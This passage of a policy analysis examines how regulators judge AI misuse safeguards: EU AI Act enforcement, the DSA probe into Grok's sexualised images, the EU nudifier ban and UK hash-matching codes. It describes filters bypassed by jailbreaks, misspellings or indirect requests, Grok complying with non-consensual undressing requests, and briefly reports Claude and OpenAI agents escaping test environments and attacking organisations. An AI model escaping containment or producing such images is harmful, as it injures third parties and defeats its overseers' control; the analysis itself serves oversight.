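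Jailbreak tests support them. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. If a rule had required biological safeguards to withstand an expert for one hour, the older model would have failed and the newer one would have passed easily. If the rule instead set a fixed percentage, a developer could meet it by testing the filter on easy requests.

These are good reasons not to put one number in the Code for every model, but much weaker reasons not to make each developer put a number in its own Model Report. Before testing, the developer could state who will attack the filter, for how long and with what access, and the highest bypass rate it will accept. It could set a new limit for each model, so the limit wouldn't go out of date. Developers would be tempted to choose easy tests, but the AI Office could see which tests they had chosen. The Code already entitles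 it to at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and to more on request.

Martino Lena proposes a public list, maintained by the regulator, of the judgment calls developers have to make. Developers would have to explain each decision, but the regulator wouldn't dictate it. For a filter, the list might include when to stop testing and which partial jailbreaks to count as failures. This would make companies easier to compare and would fit well with limits that developers set for themselves. But on its own, the list would let a company disclose a poor filter in full and still release the model, unless the AI Office stepped in.

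### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require developers to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much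 access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. It could learn a good deal from the answers about the conditions in which filters work. Virkkunen's account doesn't mention bypass rates or jailbreak tests, although the Article 55 questions may have covered them.

Checking the answers will take staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 just before its powers took effect, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version of Anthropic's newer filters, which is roughly a year's work for one person. A unit of 36 could test several models that thoroughly each year if it did little else, but it couldn't repeat the tests every time a developer changed a filter. The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations, according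 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. When the Code appeared, Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it, and the unit's 36 staff provide only some of that capacity.

The Commission has at least threatened strong measures. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

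In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information about these incidents. Uuk reports that it later asked for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This could eventually matter for filters, because a developer that can't tell what its model is doing will find it harder to show that its safeguards work.

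Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. But as of 6 December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

No publicly reported action under the Act has yet depended on whether a filter or any other misuse safeguard worked well enough. The expected investigations may not settle that question either, because they concern models that escaped from tests, and OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach without its public products' safeguards. The companies may also have a defence unrelated to safeguards, because the Act exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of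 whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

A case about a filter would probably begin with the AI Office's tests. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. This process would be slower than the US government's order against Fable 5, but the Commission would have to explain why the filter wasn't robust enough, and other developers could then use that explanation to judge their own filters.

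## The Digital Services Act and Grok's sexualised images

The European Commission is already investigating the safeguards of X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is older than the AI Act. Around the end of 2025, huge numbers of X users began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public.

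### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The DSA deals mainly with material that people post on online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, as the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains. X (2025) reported having more than 94 million such users.

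Article 34 requires these companies to look for "systemic risks" in the design, functioning and use of their service and its "related systems". The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate or public security; and harm to health, children or wellbeing, including gender-based violence. Companies must repeat the assessment every year, and before launching any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

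Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a company has found. Its first example is changing the design, features or functioning of the service. The next examples are changing the terms of use, changing content moderation, and testing and adapting algorithms.

None of these four items mentions AI filters, but a filter could come under several of them. Blocking a request before Grok makes the picture changes how a feature functions. Letting Grok make the picture and then stopping it from appearing is closer to content moderation. X could also remove image editing, which would be a design change. Article 35 says that measures "may include" its examples, so a platform, unlike the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act, doesn't have to try redesign before filtering.

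The DSA requires mitigation to be "effective", which should prevent a platform from getting credit merely for having a filter. But the DSA sets no maximum bypass rate, and its requirement that mitigation be "proportionate" limits how strict a filter can be. A platform must also consider the effect on fundamental rights, so it would struggle to justify a filter that blocked every holiday photo.

### The images

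X has offered Grok on its platform since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Users can chat with it privately, or tag its account under someone's post to get a public reply. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's own website. Requests on X for Grok to undress people in pictures grew over the following months, and rose sharply after Elon Musk, xAI's founder, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

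Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample and scaled up the result. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, counted people in "minimal attire" for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

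| Source | Images examined | Period | What counted | Share | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | Just over 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | No total |
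| Oh | One day's posts | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

The shares differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it counted swimwear as revealing clothing. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal is pending. But the New York Times estimate, which was deliberately conservative, is also well over a million.

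The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000, so each image in the sample represents about 230. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and CCDH also had to judge ages by eye. Some of the images may not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or determined whether the people shown had consented.

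AI Forensics found that Grok made the images in response to simple, direct requests, without a jailbreak. This is the most important finding for a regulator deciding how much credit a safeguard deserves. AI Forensics also found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies to other people's posts, so a picture could appear directly beneath the photo it was made from.

### What X changed, and what testers found

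Around 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". Requiring payment details makes a ban harder to evade, but by itself the limit left the feature available to every subscriber.

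On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block all users from generating such images with Grok on X in places where they are illegal. "Technological measures" could mean a filter, retraining or a new standing instruction to the model, so an outside assessor couldn't tell from the announcement what to test.

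The measures seem to have worked on the public account. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's posted images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The drop began before the announcement, so the subscriber limit may explain part of it, unless X had already switched the new measures on. The share would also have fallen if people had stopped asking for such images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

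Reuters measured the share of requests that succeeded, which is closer to a bypass rate. Nine of its reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January, including 31 where the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and Reuters could not tell whether Grok had improved.

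Some of these results may have been within X's own rules, because the reporters were in the United States and Britain, and X had promised its broader block only where the images were illegal. Reuters also did not ask for full nudity. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused identical or nearly identical requests. Other companies could already handle these requests, whether through filters or refusal training, so X would find it hard to argue that stopping them was unreasonable or technically infeasible.

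The bigger gap was that the January restrictions on X did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, including full nudity and sexual acts. After X's announcement, it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. As with an open-weight model, a filter on one route does little to stop someone who can use another. The filter on X still had some value, because it made it harder to humiliate a person in front of their own followers.

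X was also slow to remove images Grok had already posted. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct link could still view it.

### The Commission's investigation

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January, two weeks after Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had opened its own. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation mainly concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, and whether it prepared a risk report on those features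 and sent it to the Commission before launching them.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began, when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. If it runs into 2027, the Commission will have to extend its order to preserve documents.

The Grok case is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025. That fine concerned transparency, including X's "verified" badge and its failure to give researchers access to public data. Musk is trying to overturn it, and the US government has said it will join that case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an X action plan in July 2026. The plan presumably deals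 with the violations behind the fine, because the Commission had not yet ruled on Grok.

### What X's risk reports left out

Vergnolle reviewed X's three annual DSA risk reports and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. X submitted the first in 2023, before it added Grok to its service, so the criticism applies to the later two. The third covers July 2024 to June 2025, when Grok could already make images for X users. AI Forensics notes that X did treat generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. Other platforms, apart from Google, also had little new to say about the subject that year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*.

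In these reports, X estimates the "inherent" risk in an area, lists its controls, and rates the residual risk. In the third report, X concluded that its controls reduced the risk to low or medium in most areas. Vergnolle found that in one of the three reports, X calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item" because X judged that its controls were managing it.

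The low rating therefore reflected the credit X gave its own safeguards. According to AI Forensics, one of these was hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. This works well against people who repost old material, but the fingerprint of a picture Grok has just made isn't on file. Even a perfect hash-matching system would therefore have deserved almost no credit for protecting against the images that appeared that winter.

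Vergnolle calls the disconnect between X's rating and what happened on the platform "striking". The rating looks worse in hindsight, because even the latest report covers a period that ended six months before the surge. A low rating might have been defensible for material that users uploaded themselves. But the DSA also requires a separate assessment before a company launches a risky feature. X wrote that it had a process for identifying such features and that all its products went through safety checks before launch. If X did check Grok's image editing, it should be able to show the Commission the results.

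### Filters, scope or enforcement?

Grok's filters failed, but users got sexualised images just by asking, whereas testers had to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", and cites reports that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Once X restricted the public account, the share of revealing images dropped within days. X could probably have prevented much of the harm with ordinary safeguards.

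X left Grok out of its assessments, so the assessments gave it no reason to notice that those safeguards were missing. The DSA required X to include Grok if the chatbot is part of X's service or one of its "related systems", a term the DSA doesn't define. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, argues that Grok may well qualify. Users can reach it from a tab on X and post its pictures directly, and when xAI bought X, Musk said the two companies' futures were "intertwined". Vergnolle studied how the companies and their products fit together and concludes more firmly that Grok is either part of the service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

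X could reasonably point out in its defence that lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly for companies that host other people's material. Yaşar accepts that content a platform generates itself doesn't fit easily within it. X limited its third report to its "designated service". In public, X and Musk have mostly put the responsibility on users. Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X says that it applies its rules to AI-generated content as it does to any other content, and that it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It also admitted "lapses in safeguards" at xAI. When Reuters asked about its later tests, xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

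Punishing users is a fair response to a crime, but it doesn't replace a risk assessment. A platform can usually act only after someone uploads an image, whereas Grok's operator receives the request before the image is made and can refuse it.

Leaving Grok out of X's DSA report could also weaken the AI Act. Under recital 118 of that Act, the Commission presumes that a powerful model built into a very large platform meets the Act's systemic-risk duties, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. This is meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice, but if X relied on the presumption and left Grok out of its DSA report, neither assessment would cover the chatbot. AI Forensics says the DSA doesn't cover Grok's separate website and app, which leaves them to the AI Act and other laws, including the EU ban on AI "nudification" tools that took effect in December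 2026.

Enforcement also failed, though at a later stage. X had already submitted reports in 2023 and 2024, but the Commission opened its Grok investigation only after the images had spread. In a recent case, the Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028. Vergnolle also points to intense pressure from the US government to scale back enforcement of the DSA.

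The Meta case shows that the Commission is willing to consider more than whether controls exist. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticised Meta because the risk had stayed largely unchanged over four annual reports, and it suggested specific improvements, such as verifying advertisers. Meta can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If the Commission judged X in the same way, it would ask what Grok's safeguards had prevented.

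Of the three failures, scope seems the most important to fix first. The Commission could make clear that a platform must assess any chatbot it builds into its service, without settling how good a filter has to be. AI Forensics also wants the Commission to clarify that the model's developer shares responsibility with the platform. However, wider scope alone might not have changed much at X. The company rated the spread of abuse material as low risk because it had controls, and it could have rated Grok as low risk for the same reason.

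### ChatGPT under the same duties

The Commission will soon face the scope question again because it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including those in Articles 34 and 35.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that its decision doesn't appear to separate the service's functions. They see a case for treating the chat as a "related system"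 of the search engine, but the Commission has not settled the point. It designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service.

If the assessment doesn't cover the chat, OpenAI could report on how ChatGPT selects and ranks news sources without explaining how it responds to a suicidal teenager. If it does, OpenAI will have to show that the filters and refusal training protecting that teenager work. Whether the DSA covers the biology and cybersecurity filters is less clear. Its list of risks includes public security but doesn't specifically mention weapons or hacking, so the AI Act will probably remain the main law for those filters.

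Outsiders will also be better able to check OpenAI's answers, because independent auditors will examine its compliance and approved researchers will be able to request data to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A researcher could ask for a filter's bypass and false-positive rates, at least for the search function. If OpenAI refused, it would risk a penalty like the one X received for withholding data from researchers.

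## The EU ban on sexual deepfake systems: legality depends on safeguards

The DSA requires large platforms to reduce risks but mostly lets them choose how. The AI Act goes further for one kind of harm: since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Whether the ban covers a general image generator depends on how good the generator's safeguards are.

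### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk rules, added two points to the banned practices in Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material. Point (bb) exempts people with a defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime.

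Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover that particular use of AI, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to software turning it into a sex video.

Recital 12, part of the regulation's introduction, makes the adult half of the ban narrower than it may sound. It lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban still allows pictures in which these are covered and there is no sexual activity, which would include many of the bikini images of adults that Grok posted on X. It also allows cartoons and nudes of people who don't exist.

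According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that most companies face the higher of the two figures, but small and medium-sized firms face the lower. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most €140,000. The lower cap matters because most of the harm comes from small sites, which are often offshore, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026).

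### Where the safeguards come in

Article 5(1a) bans supplying these systems in only two situations. The first is when the system is intended to make the forbidden material, as with "nudifier" sites that offer to undress people in photos. The second can apply to any image generator and has two conditions. The forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without "significant technical modification". The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

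Those words are in the article itself, so they bind companies and courts. Recital 12 explains them. A recital creates no duties of its own, but judges use recitals to interpret a law. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The draft complements the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned AI practices, which it describes as non-binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

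Two companies could therefore offer image models with identical weights, and one service could be legal while the other was banned, because only the first had an effective filter. A regulator assessing risk can give a mediocre filter partial credit, but under Article 5 a filter that falls just short of "adequate" gets none.

Recital 12 says the ban shouldn't prevent providers from developing the technical ability to make images, so a model can keep that ability if something reliably stops people from misusing it. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, said "we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). That is true of nudifier sites but overstated for general image models.

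### Which measures count

Recital 12 lists measures that a provider could use, without ranking them. They vary a great deal in how well they would survive if someone downloaded the model:

| Measure named in recital 12 | Where it works | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | In the model's weights | Stays until someone retrains the model |
| Refusal training | In the model's weights | Stays until fine-tuning removes it |
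| Safe prompt design and output controls | Mostly outside the model | User can usually leave them out |
| Prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering | External filters | User can leave them out |
| Usage restrictions | Accounts or licence terms | Only the licence terms remain |
| Abuse detection, notice and action | The running service | Lost |

Model-level safety may have a legal advantage over filters, although the law doesn't rank it higher. If a developer removes so much nudity from the training data that the model can't produce a convincing nude, the forbidden material may never be a "reproducible outcome". The provider then wouldn't need a filter to stay legal, but a provider whose model can make such images needs safeguards that work.

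Removing unlawful images after complaints isn't enough, because the article requires providers to prevent the material as well as correct misuse. Under Recital 12, preventive measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence, but neither the article nor the recital prescribes a test, a maximum bypass rate or an outside evaluator. The recital is also slightly less strict than the article, since safeguards could "sufficiently reduce" a risk without "reliably" preventing it. The article should prevail if the two conflict.

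Testing can create legal problems, because a tester has to try to make child abuse images to find out whether a system will produce them. Recital 13 gives red-teaming to check compliance with the ban as an example of legitimate use, but whether a tester has a defence still depends on national law. For images of adults, a company can test with photos of volunteers who have consented.

One successful bypass doesn't automatically make a system illegal. Under the recital, safeguards should withstand foreseeable tricks that don't involve significant technical changes, which presumably include rewording a request. When someone bypasses the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for that system. A company that runs its own service can repair the filter and track misuse. The recital sets no deadline for the repair.

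A person who gets round the filter may also be breaking the law, because Article 5 bans using a system to make forbidden material. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, says this applies to private individuals too. That seems doubtful, because the ban on use covers "deployers", and the AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo would more likely be liable under criminal law than under the AI Act.

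### Open-weight image models

The AI Act exempts some open-source software from its rules, but not from the bans in Article 5. Alexandersson notes that it is still unclear whether publishing weights alone counts as supplying an AI *system*. The ban much more clearly covers someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to undress people and offers the result as a finished tool.

The civil-society group AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable way others might misuse their models, arguing that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that the law takes account of this concern. Anyone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered system. Under the recital, which corrections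 are reasonable also depends on how the developer released the model, presumably because nobody can repair copies already downloaded.

Much will depend on how courts interpret "significant technical modification", which the article doesn't define. Leaving out Stable Diffusion's original safety checker would hardly count as one, so an optional filter of this kind probably shouldn't protect a developer. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit images is much more likely to count. If courts interpret the term this way, cleaning the training data will protect an open-weight developer far more than supplying a filter will, even though the recital lists both.

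These models are already a large part of the problem. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes AI Forensics tests from July 2026 in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. In October, Shultz and colleagues asked for the ban to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models. They also wanted it to cover "gateway" sites, which link to a nudifier from a page about a named person. They found such pages about 22 members of the European Parliament. A gateway site may not run any AI itself, so a ban on AI systems doesn't clearly cover it.

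### Two invented providers

Suppose two companies run photo-editing services with models that can produce realistic nudes. The first company's keyword filter blocks 97 of 100 requests containing words such as "naked" or "undress". When testers misspell those words or describe the result indirectly, 70 of 100 requests produce a nude image.

The second company can't point to a figure as impressive as 97%. It removed most of the explicit pictures from its training data but missed some, and its output filter fails to recognise one nude image in five. It also limits new accounts and bans repeat offenders. Given the same 100 reworded requests, its model makes only 10 nude images. The output filter catches eight of them, so two get through.

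The first company is almost certainly breaking the law. Misspelling a word is foreseeable and takes no technical skill, and the trick works most of the time. Adding each new spelling to its list as users complain would help the company meet its duty to correct misuse, but wouldn't reliably prevent it.

The second company has a much better case if it ran the test and kept the results, but it could still lose. If users make 10,000 such attempts a month, about 200 images get past the safeguards, and an authority might not consider that reliable prevention. If competitors' filters miss only one nude in 100, an authority could also object that the company's output filter falls short of the state of the art. However, judging each part separately would be a poor reading of the law, because compliance with the article depends on whether the safeguards prevent the outcome, and together these mostly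 do.

### Too vague, or too strict?

One objection to the standard is that "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" are too vague. A company could install the cheapest filter it can find and call it adequate until an authority disagrees. With a numerical limit, the company would at least know when it had failed to comply.

The recital partly addresses this complaint because it calls for demonstrable results and ties the standard to the state of the art, which rises as filters improve. A keyword list might have been acceptable in 2022 but would be hard to defend now. But the best-known services aren't a secure benchmark. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for sexual images of people, and that users can get round those blocks. Either some leading services are at risk of being illegal, or "reliably" allows for some failures and an authority will have to decide how many.

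The ban could also lead companies to block too much. A provider that lets forbidden images through risks a fine of up to 7% of its turnover, while Article 5 has no penalty for refusing lawful requests. A filter can't determine from a photo whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, and it may not reliably distinguish real people from invented ones. The easiest way to avoid a fine is to refuse all realistic nudity, including an artist's invented figure or an adult's edits of their own pictures.

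Lawmakers tried to limit overblocking. They excluded medical uses, clothing try-on apps and edits that don't make an existing image more revealing, and in recital 14 they described the ban as "closely tailored". But these exceptions allow providers to permit such uses without requiring them to, so some overblocking seems likely. This seems acceptable for most general image services, although it will affect artists and sex educators more than other users.

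### The first day

On the morning the ban took effect, Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis checked the ten most-visited nudifier websites and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The traffic firm Similarweb estimated that the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The one inaccessible site, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

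A site's legality depends on its safeguards, not just on whether people can reach it, so the two researchers tested the safeguards too. They uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent.

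The checkbox gave only the appearance of compliance. For systems intended to make intimate images, recital 12 calls for means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A site might, for example, require that person to confirm on live video. The woman in the test picture didn't exist, so nobody could have consented on her behalf, and the sites had no way of knowing whether the user who ticked the box was telling the truth.

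This evidence comes from a single day, and reports of it by other outlets and politicians don't independently confirm it. Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned the research. Still, the sites had more than four months after the law's publication to add safeguards or leave the EU market. Shultz said the ban was "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

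National authorities will do much of the enforcement, alongside the AI Office, but some are more prepared than others. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, Köver reports. Austria had not named an authority by the day the ban began, according to its Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Commission has also used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the spread of these tools. That could reduce traffic to the sites even if authorities cannot reach their operators.

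Proving that a safeguard is inadequate may be harder than finding the site. The researchers used an artificial face to avoid undressing a real person without consent, but point (ba) protects only identifiable people, so a site could claim that it would have blocked a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see in full how the sites process uploaded photos, or creating a legal safe harbour for testers to use real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

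## Rules that list filters: Britain's online safety codes and China's AI standard

The EU's deepfake ban depends on words such as "adequate" and "reliably", and a company may not learn what they mean until an authority or court rules on its case. Britain and China have tried to be more specific by listing the safeguards they expect. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, publishes codes that name particular measures, and a platform that adopts them counts as obeying the law. China's standard for generative AI is much more detailed and even specifies how many forbidden keywords a company should collect.

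### Following the code counts as obeying the law

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and services where users share content. Among other duties, these services must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering certain illegal content, including child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. Section 49 adds a safe harbour for these services. A provider "is to be treated as complying" with a duty if it takes the measures that a code recommends for that duty, except any that aren't relevant to its service.

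A provider may choose measures outside the code, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025) notes that the provider must record them. Ofcom must then consider whether they extend across the whole service and, where appropriate, protect free expression and privacy. A company therefore has to defend a filter it invents, even one better than the code's, but not the filter the code lists.

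This can leave a known risk unaddressed. Suppose a photo-sharing site adds an AI image generator, and its staff write in the risk assessment that people could use it to make new abuse images. The site adopts every relevant measure in the code, but none of them would stop a newly made image. Under section 49 the site has met its safety duty, even though it has done little about a danger it identified itself. Ofcom describes its job as judging whether sites "have taken appropriate steps", but under the Act this site already counts as having done so.

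However, section 49 doesn't extend the safe harbour to the duty to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment. Ofcom could still act against the site if it had never assessed its image generator, even if it had followed the code faithfully. This matters for X, which left Grok out of its risk reports to the European Commission.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching was one of the filters in Ofcom's first codes, and X also listed it among its controls in its EU reports. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* explains that the codes expected high-risk providers, including small file-hosting services, to use it against child abuse images. Offenders often use these small services to distribute such images.

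Specialists first confirm that an image is illegal and store a fingerprint of it, called a hash. In a simple method, software shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares. It writes 1 for each square that is lighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, which gives a hash of 64 digits. When someone uploads a picture *x*, the software compares its hash, h(x), with every stored hash hᵢ and blocks the upload if, for any of them,

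d(h(x), hᵢ) ≤ t

where d is the number of digits that differ and t is a threshold chosen by the operator. Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality changes only a few digits, so with a threshold of 10 the copy still matches.

If the hash digits of unrelated pictures were random, two such pictures would differ in about 32 digits, and the chance of their differing in 10 or fewer would be about one in 100 million. But software that compared each upload with a million stored hashes would still wrongly block about one harmless upload in 100, so real systems use longer hashes.

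A picture that an AI model has just made has no stored hash, so the software treats it like any other unrelated picture. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, because the software would start blocking holiday photos about as readily as new abuse images.

Hash matching prevents more harm when people share the same pictures repeatedly. A good system can stop nearly all of 1,000 uploads of one known image, but it stops none of 1,000 newly generated images that are each uploaded once. An assessor therefore can't decide how much credit the filter deserves without knowing whether a service faces known images or new ones.

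### Ofcom adds to the list

Ofcom has responded to gaps in the codes by adding measures. In May 2026 it extended hash matching to intimate images shared without consent, including explicit deepfakes (Ofcom, *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). The measure covers three kinds of service at high risk of this abuse: pornography sites, file-storage and file-sharing services, and services with more than 700,000 monthly users in Britain. It also covers large services at medium risk (Ofcom, *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the new measures in place.

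The extension should spare victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly, one of the aims in the government's explanatory memorandum, *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*. But it targets "known" images, so it could have helped against Grok's pictures only after someone had identified each one and added it to a database.

In November Ofcom went further, recommending in its *Statement* (2026) that certain services use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. That requires something like a classifier, which judges what a picture shows instead of matching it to a known image. This addresses the weakness of hash matching, but the filter's quality matters much more. A classifier can miss a new abuse image or mistake a family's beach photo for one, so two platforms that both have "detection technology" may offer very different protection.

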